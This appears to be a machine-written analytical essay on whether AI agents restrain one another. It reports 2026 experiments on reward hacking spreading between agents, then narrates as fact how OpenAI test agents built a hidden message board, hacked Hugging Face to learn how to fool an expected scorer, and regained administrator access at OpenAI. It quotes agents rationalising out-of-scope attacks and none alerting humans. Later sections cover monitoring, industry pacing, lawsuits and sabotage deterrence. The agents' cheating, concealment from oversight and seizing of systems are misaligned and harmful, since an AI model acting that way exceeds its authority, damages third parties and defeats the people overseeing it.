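Other agents may learn from an offence as well as from its penalty. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. Agents were instructed to report any task they couldn't complete and not to write code just to pass the faulty test.

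Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record.

Vaid then showed agents the same cheat with different labels. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied the cheat when the record showed it had been accepted, and 68% still copied it when the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. In another, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but of the 172 agents that then saw them, 59 also cheated.

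This looks inconsistent with the toner experiment, where news of another company's fine made Grok far more obedient. The results may differ because the purchasing agent gave up less by obeying. It could follow the law and still buy toner, only at a higher price. A programming agent that obeyed had to fail the test or abandon the task, and it could still see working code for the cheat in the record, even though the cheat had been rejected. Other agents might similarly learn how to seize servers from a detailed public account of an agent doing so, even if the account ended with that agent's shutdown.

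Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record contained no verdict on the cheat, but 82% did if it showed that the cheat had already been accepted. Vaid also planted one persistent cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where agents could see only their neighbours' work. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

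Seeing a cheat accepted made agents more likely to cheat later, but replacing the instance removed most of this effect. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted also cheated on a second problem, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't. When a new instance took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Replacing the instance wouldn't have worked on Anchor, because the new one would have received the same prompt.

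Vaid planted the first cheat in most of these experiments, and passing a faulty test is a much smaller offence than seizing resources. The results also depended on the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

### Whether a penalty reaches the next model

Models differ enough for selection to matter. In the toner experiment, average compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% depending on the model. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite a case in which one of Anthropic's models had attacked outside systems during a British government test. When Anthropic replayed the situation, that model began the attack 83% of the time, and newer models did so between 0% and 13% of the time. So developers can produce a better-behaved successor, though this doesn't show that penalties lead them to do it.

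A developer can also build the penalty into training, where it affects every later copy. Idowu and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Chica and colleagues in which simple pricing programs learned to keep prices high together. Collusion fell almost to zero when the researchers added a penalty to the learning process whenever a program charged more than the market average.

Such a penalty can also teach language models to hide their intentions. Vaid cites work by Baker and colleagues (2025), who used a monitor to read models' written reasoning during training and penalised the models when that reasoning revealed cheating. Under strong training pressure, the models kept cheating but stopped writing down that they intended to.

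## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In most of these experiments, researchers gave agents a way to punish or report one another and watched what the agents did with it. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents had an unplanned chance to police one another.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to obtain a secret code. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet, but the agents found a way to leave notes on a shared internal system. This became a message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

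The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed the actions and written reasoning of about 1,300 agents, mostly from 7 to 13 July.

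### A narrow goal that many agents could not reach

Each agent had the bounded goal of passing one test. But some of the tests were impossible, because the flaw gave no access to the code. OpenAI says in its technical report that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among them.

A satiable goal limits an agent's expansion only if the agent can achieve it. An agent given an impossible test might always benefit from more information or more computers until its time ran out, just as it would if its goal were open-ended.

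The agents' fear of being penalized for cheating made their behavior worse. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to calculate the secret codes without using the flaws, and submitting those codes would have been enough to pass. But they had read the paper describing the test, and they believed that an AI scorer would read the record of their actions and disqualify any agent that had cheated. OpenAI was not running any such check. The agents spent the next few days looking for ways to fool the scorer they expected, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to learn how it worked.

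The imagined penalty deterred the agents from submitting the codes, but it didn't make them give up cheating. They worked to hide it instead, which led to a much more serious offence.

The investigators had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack around its busiest hour. It classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 66 as having a broader interest in obtaining computer systems or login details. Many agents whose only assignment was a test had come to want access for its own sake. However, at least one leading agent seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when its helpers found no link to its own task, which is how a bounded agent should behave.

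### Agents that noticed and told nobody

Many agents recognised that they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server", which excluded Hugging Face. Another accepted that the attack was out of scope but added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The excuse that peers were doing it resembles the way cheating spread between teammates in Vaid's experiments.

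Ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did. One agent reportedly declined to take part at all after concluding that another agent was uploading malicious data. A second kept using login details it had no right to, but avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began soon joined in. Some of the others (up to about 50) may also have refused, or they may have been busy with something else.

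The investigators searched all the transcripts for agents that tried to warn a human. They found between three and six that considered it and none that did it. The recorded reasons were:

- *It was not their task.* One agent wondered whether to report exposed login details and decided that this wasn't its job.
- *They saw no route.* "We can notify? No user," wrote an agent that had recognised a serious security breach. Agents on the board had found ways onto the internet, and one had come across working email credentials, but none of those that thought of warning a human went looking for a way to do it.
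- *They treated the board as the authority.* An agent that saw a private key in some logs called for urgent containment, but it addressed the call to the other agents.

The penalty argument assumes that other agents will notice an expansion and try to get it stopped. Hundreds of agents noticed this one, but none tried to get it stopped. They expected the attack to help them and did not share Hugging Face's losses, so this was not a volunteer's dilemma. Ye and Steinhardt's fishing agents, by contrast, had their own catch to protect when they reported overfishing.

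If the 1,200 agents had acted independently, and each had a 0.25% chance of alerting a human, the chance of at least one alert would have been about 95%. But about 95% of the agents involved in the attack were running on the same model, so they were far from independent, and Drexler's warning about collusion among similar systems applies.

### Vetoes, holds and pressure to contribute

The agents did restrain one another in smaller matters. The one that found the email credentials considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to private data. It was uneasy about this and asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent, 38148C, replied that the email would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get past security) and vetoed it. The first agent obeyed. Yet 38148C was apparently the same agent that had found the Hugging Face logins and worked out the first way in.

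Agents could also declare a "hold", which asked others to leave a shared file or system alone. In one team, a file disappeared while the agent responsible for it was silent. A teammate had a spare copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace it. It looked up how the team had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later came back and thanked it.

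Other cases went less well. One agent gave the rest about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then took their silence as consent. Some agents ignored holds, and at least one angrily accused another of overwriting its work. After a case of mistaken identity on 13 July, agents began signing important messages cryptographically so others could check who had sent them. By the end of that day, at least 19 had published keys.

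Within five days, a group of agents had developed rules, owners and a way to settle conflicts, partly resembling the communities Ostrom studied. But nearly all the rules protected the shared project from its members' mistakes and did not protect outsiders. One agent had obtained login details for another company's cloud service. It noted that the board had placed no hold on them, so it concluded that it was free to see what they opened.

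Agents also pressured others that hesitated. One agent had promised to run an experiment that would probably ruin its own test, then tried to delay. Another told it that the result would save hundreds of agents and asked it to "please honor commit". The reluctant agent wrote that its gut feeling was not to throw away its remaining time, but it decided to keep the promise. Boyd and Richerson warned that punishment can sustain cooperation "or anything else". Here, moral pressure had a similar effect without any punishment.

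One agent with an unusually large budget sent out about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and others passed its orders down. The other agents did not resist it the way Boehm's foragers resisted would-be chiefs. They had little reason to object, since its plans were supposed to help everyone pass.

### Cooperation without free-riding

The investigators noticed no free-riding on the shared project, such as an agent using the others' discoveries while working only on its own test, or talking the others into doing its work. A small fraction of agents stayed with their own tasks, and agents preferred work that would also help themselves. But most shared what they found, usually without asking for anything in return.

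Some agents went further and risked their own tests. The agents could learn what the scorer did after a submission only if one of them submitted its answer, which ended that agent's run. Several did this to send back information they could never use themselves. Another volunteered for an experiment that might crash its machine. It never reported back, and within ten minutes the others were warning everyone not to repeat the experiment.

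Reasoning models kept their tokens in the public goods games, while these agents helped each other, but many of them gave up little by doing so. Posting a discovery takes one message, whereas a player who gives a token to the pot loses it. The agents that recruited volunteers looked for others that were running out of time, or that expected the scorer to disqualify them because they had already seen their secret code. One volunteer still had a very large budget, but it reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

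Agents with more to lose were more careful. The agent that had first suggested spying on the scorer prepared an ambitious version of the experiment for its own submission but deleted it minutes before submitting because it estimated the risk to its own test at more than 10% and saw almost no benefit.

Training probably contributed too. OpenAI had trained the main model to persist and to collaborate with other agents, and later found that some agents had learned during training to use improvised channels when the official one was switched off. Agents like these might also cooperate to stop an expansionist agent if they wanted to. The incident suggests that free-riding may be a smaller obstacle to policing among AI agents than a lack of interest in policing.

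### How much one incident can show

The agents came from one developer, OpenAI. The investigators found only two models in the attack. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. A mix of agents working for rival owners might have had more reason to object.

The setting also encouraged the attack. The agents' task was to break into software, many of them could not succeed honestly, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full ability. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make agents over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. The result is preliminary and OpenAI has an interest in it, but it suggests that the same model can behave very differently under other instructions.

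Wijk and colleagues estimate that their records cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. From the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched, they selected ones that had used the board, so an agent that refused to look for such a channel would not appear.

The investigators also had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse it. The model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. Its search for agents that considered alerting humans returned ten results, some of them wrong, which is why the count is a range. The finding that no agent raised the alarm is safer, because OpenAI's account of how it discovered the attack gives it some support. That account mentions security alerts and conversations with Hugging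 Face, but no warning from an agent.

### How long it took to cut them off

Since no agent called for help, stopping the attack was up to people and their security software. They had several chances.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 27 June | Used an earlier message board and probed OpenAI's internal network | OpenAI's on-call staff investigated an alert and let the test continue |
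| 4–6 July | Overloaded the system that held the board | OpenAI took the system offline and replaced it, which erased the board |
| 7–8 July | Built a new board | OpenAI restarted the tests |
| 11–12 July | Broke into Hugging Face and spread through its systems | |
| 13 July | Lost access to Hugging Face and turned back to OpenAI's systems | Hugging Face locked them out |
| 19–20 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's research systems | OpenAI investigated an alert, stopped the test and learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face |
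| 23–25 July | | OpenAI shut down the research model's family, then stopped all training and use of the model |

Erasing the first board achieved little, because the agents that used it kept the same tendencies. The first of the new agents started at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and some were exchanging messages again by 17:00 the next day.

At Hugging Face, the agents went from running commands on one machine to administrator-level control of several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. The attack began on a Saturday and ended on a Monday, with the agents' last recorded action there coming about 46 hours after the first commands. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of the company's own report, several security tools detected signs of the attack, but nobody connected the signs or treated them as urgent enough. In its *Security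 incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face says that serious alerts now reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

Luck may have limited the damage. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at once, including all 11 of the attack's main coordinators. The investigators suspect that some outside process ended their runs, but they don't know what it was. By the time Hugging Face locked the agents out, about a day and a half later, the group was much smaller.

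The lockout worked well. Hugging Face needed no coalition to shut the agents out of machines it owned, and it also got them removed from a rented server they had been using as a base. Some of the remaining agents found that their logins had stopped working, and one told the board that this line of attack no longer worked. But Hugging Face could not stop the agents themselves, and neither it nor OpenAI knew whose they were. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. It learned that the agents were its own on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen logins and heard that the company had already cancelled them because of the attack (Willison 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

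During that extra week, the agents' work remained in place after many of them had stopped running. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI research model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access inside OpenAI. Anyone who cuts off a group of agents therefore also has to find, before the next agents arrive, what the group has stored for others to use.

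## Whether humans bear the cost of stopping AI agents

By the end of July 2026, OpenAI had shut down the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Whoever prevented another such attack would spend time and money, but most of the benefit would go to others, such as the companies the next agents might have attacked.

| Who could act | What they can do | What they give up | Who else benefits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
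| The developer | Stop the agents, withdraw the model, delay the next one | Revenue, research time, its lead over rivals | Everyone its agents might harm |
| The victim | Lock the agents out and publish what happened | Staff time and some embarrassment | Other possible victims, if it publishes |
| A state's attorney general, through the courts | Seek fines and orders against the developer | Public money, perhaps the goodwill of a large employer | People in every other state |
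| A national legislature | Limit every developer in the country | Economic growth, perhaps a lead over other countries | The rest of the world |
| A rival country | Threaten or sabotage the project | Safety from retaliation or war | All other countries |

A company that drives agents off its own servers keeps most of the benefit, so it will usually do this without encouragement. The other actions are largely public goods.

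### What OpenAI gave up

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company quarantined the weights of the main model behind the attack. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) says the company also paused *reinforcement learning* for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, models practise tasks and earn rewards for success. At publication, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company had also paused research that let models run code or use tools with internet access, and much of that research had not resumed.

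These losses were real and affected both the model and the firm. But OpenAI had selfish reasons to accept them. Its agents had taken control of part of its own research systems, and its next model, Astra, seemed like it might be dangerously good at hacking. Much of this work would have made sense even if the agents had never affected another company. The delay was also short, since Astra models were in public use by October.

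OpenAI's choices before the attack are better evidence of what a developer will do for others. It had monitored its agents' reasoning in the work it considered riskiest, but it saved money by not doing so in these tests. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that keeping close track of agents' logs is "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI now says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, which bore part of the loss.

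OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the agents it watches, so a rival that skips it can run 120 agents with the computing power OpenAI needs for 100. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they must pause the work. If that works as planned, people would step in after about an hour, much less time than the agents at Hugging Face took to gain administrator-level control.

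### The price of slowing down alone

A developer that pauses for longer also loses ground to rivals that don't. On 28 July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They write that companies and countries face "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, but they do not yet ask anyone to slow down.

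The signers sacrificed little, because OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Mowshowitz quotes a count showing that about 10% of Anthropic's employees signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of those at Google and its AI lab, DeepMind. Still, an industry's chief scientists rarely ask for the means to restrain it.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a game in which each player does better by racing, whatever the others do, although all would prefer that everyone slowed down. Suppose there are four developers, and a month's pause by any one would save each of them $200 million in expected harm and save the rest of the world billions. A developer that paused alone would save itself $200 million but lose $500 million, mostly because customers would leave for its rivals.

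If all four developers pause, each saves $800 million and might lose only $100 million, because no rival gets ahead. That would leave each $700 million better off. A developer that secretly kept going would still save $600 million from the other three pauses, so it would gain by cheating if the customers it won were worth more than $100 million. An agreement removes most of the cost of restraint, but it needs a limit that others can check.

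In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested *perplexity*, which is how badly a model predicts text, as a shared measure, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. On 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before each increase in capability.

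Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's record on a closely related measure and offered to collaborate, but pointed out that the measure covers only the first stage of training and ignores reinforcement learning. A company could make its models more capable by doing more reinforcement learning and still stay within the limit, so it would look restrained to anyone checking the agreed number.

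Both companies gave up some secrecy in this exchange but had not yet agreed on a limit. Anthropic had also promised, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like that of its own risk staff. Such evaluators could catch cheating that a single number would not reveal.

A law would bind even the companies that never volunteer. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses legislative proposals by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, including outside audits and a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. Some investors suspect that the leading companies want such rules to keep out smaller competitors. That could be their motive even if the rules would also make everyone safer.

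### One lawsuit and many appeals

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the company misled the public about its safety practices and that its experiments are a *public nuisance*, a legal term for interference with rights that a community shares. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* objects that everyone who uses an internet-connected computer has to pay for protection against AI companies' unsafe tests. A successful suit would shift some of that cost to OpenAI.

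According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from the alleged violations, and pay $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. OpenAI had told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each defendant, the fines would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If the court instead counted violations per misled customer, a million such customers would bring the fines to $5 billion. The orders to change its practices could matter more than either sum, because they could affect how OpenAI trains and tests its next models.

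In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesman said the suit appears to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He has a point, because if only one developer has to slow down, its customers may move to others whose agents are no more restrained.

The suit could also lead other developers to publish less about incidents. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* notes that OpenAI was not required to publish so much about the attack, and Bonta cites the company's own reports against it. But voluntary disclosure wasn't working well either, since OpenAI had made only 27 of the incidents public, according to the complaint. A legal duty to report would remove the advantage of keeping quiet, if someone checked that companies complied.

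Other states had done less about the attack. In August, fifteen attorneys general wrote to tell OpenAI to preserve its records, as MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports. A letter takes little effort, and if California wins, their residents will be safer too. This looks like free-riding, although some of them may have been gathering evidence for suits of their own. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm its chatbots had allegedly done to children and other users. States seem more willing to sue over harm to their own residents than over an attack on one company's servers.

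International responses imposed even smaller burdens. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that six countries and ten companies signed a declaration on 9 November promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. Signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. The declaration sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, so signatories can keep their promises without giving up much. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework with independent oversight within a year (*UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, Al Jazeera, 2026).

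### Do warning shots work?

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", meaning an incident that reveals a danger before it does irreparable harm. Some people expect such incidents to bring in the rules that argument alone could not. Others expect competition and dependence on AI to blunt the response. In early December, the reactions stood as follows:

| Reaction | Status | What it reaches |
| --- | --- | --- |
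| OpenAI's quarantine of the main model | Penalty already imposed | The model |
| OpenAI's training pause and new monitoring | Losses already incurred | The firm and its later models |
| The employees' letter | Request to the US government | Nobody yet |
| California's suit | Penalty sought, court yet to rule | The firm, if California wins |
| The Paris Call | Promise | The firms and governments that signed |
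| The UN Secretary-General's call | Request to governments | Nobody yet |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Proposal to other developers | Firms that agree |

The only penalties in force were those OpenAI had imposed on itself. That favours the sceptics, but only four and a half months had passed since OpenAI discovered the attack, and courts and legislatures often take years to act.

The better evidence for the hopeful view comes from chatbots. Platformer describes a study by Transluce, an AI evaluation lab, that simulated conversations with 690,853 users in distress. OpenAI's GPT-4o encouraged users' delusions in 82% of chats, while its successor GPT-5.6 Sol did so in about 6%. Anthropic's and Google's models improved similarly, but xAI's Grok 4.5 still encouraged delusions 36% of the time. Platformer attributes the improvements partly to lawsuits over users' suicides, though bad publicity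 alone might have had the same effect. Even so, the improvements suggest that pressure on a firm can change how its next model behaves. But a chatbot that doesn't encourage delusions is probably also a better product, whereas a developer that slows down gives up some of its lead.

Sceptics mostly point to the harm a slowdown would do. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI, so a slowdown would shrink many people's savings. American companies and officials also fear that China would take the lead. Both obstacles may grow. Once hospitals and ministries rely on agents for daily work, switching them off will do more damage than in 2026. A government that waits for a more frightening incident may therefore find it harder to respond.

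Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the attack, gave the most alarming assessment. Platformer quotes Cotra's judgment that the attack was "more than 50% of the way" from the cheating known six months earlier to a complete takeover by AI. The figure describes how serious the agents' behaviour was, not the probability of a takeover. Cotra forecast that within six months, agents would probably be able to keep a hidden rogue deployment running inside an AI company. Such a deployment could then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring, until the company had handed most of its work to agents it no longer controlled.

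Cotra also doubted that another warning would be as clear. The agents in the July 2026 attack were trying to fool an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from people. A group that tried to hide might leave no incident to react to, and a company that found an incident could quietly fix the symptoms. If Cotra is right, the response to this attack matters more than a later response to a series of attacks would.

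The attack became public because the agents broke into somebody else's computers. If they had stayed inside OpenAI, people outside the company might have learned of it much later or not at all. Outsiders can pressure a developer only over incidents they hear about, and the agents Cotra worries about most would stay inside the company.

### Sabotage between rival states

A government that can't restrain a foreign developer by law might attack its data centres. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that rivals would sabotage any country's bid to dominate the world through AI, and that this threat should deter countries from trying. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

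The argument is that a country building AI far more capable than people threatens its rivals whether or not it keeps control of it. If it keeps control, it could dominate everyone else, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger. Rivals might therefore start by spying on the project, then secretly corrupt its training or hack its power supply, and as a last resort bomb its data centres. This would be balancing by force. Free-riding is also less of a problem here, because the United States and China each have enough at stake to act alone, though smaller countries would probably leave it to them.

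The threat works only if rivals can see a dangerous project in time. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that they may miss one, because counting chips and data centres can fail to reveal an advance in methods. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, surprised American observers in early 2025 with a model that rivalled much more expensive ones. Arnold's argument gained support in 2026, when even OpenAI took a week to learn that its own agents had attacked another company. Spies might notice a problem sooner than OpenAI's staff did, but a government could hardly count on it.

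Rivals also need a *red line*, a step that everyone knows will trigger sabotage. *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) objects that AI progress is gradual and has no step as unmistakable as a missile launch. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence has often worked with blurry lines, and that the most important one is AI improving itself without people. That line is blurry too, because it is hard to say how much of the work AI must do before an attack is justified. According to Axios, Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. A country could also use salami tactics, handing a little more of its research to AI each month.

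Finally, rivals must be able to do enough damage. The July attack suggests they could, at least with software. If test agents could take over part of OpenAI's research systems, a foreign intelligence service probably could too. But OpenAI has since strengthened its defences, and a government that expected sabotage could spread its computers over many sites or bury them. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, doubt the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate if attacked, whereas under this proposal a country would have to strike a rival that had not yet attacked anyone.

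It might also have to strike repeatedly, because sabotage delays a project without ending it. Suppose each act of sabotage sets a rival back six months and has a 10% chance of starting a war. Holding the rival back for four years would take eight acts, with about a 57% chance of at least one war.

Another danger is that people will blame the wrong party. Hugging Face did not know whose agents had broken into its systems until OpenAI told it. A government whose training run failed might blame a foreign rival for damage done by its own agents, and retaliate.

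Even successful sabotage would do little to favour restrained agents over expansionist ones. The trigger for sabotage is a project's capability, so a strike would destroy a restrained agent as readily as an expansionist one. The projects most likely to survive would be the best hidden and most widely dispersed. If an expansionist agent had already copied itself to computers in other countries, bombing the data centre where it began would leave those copies running.
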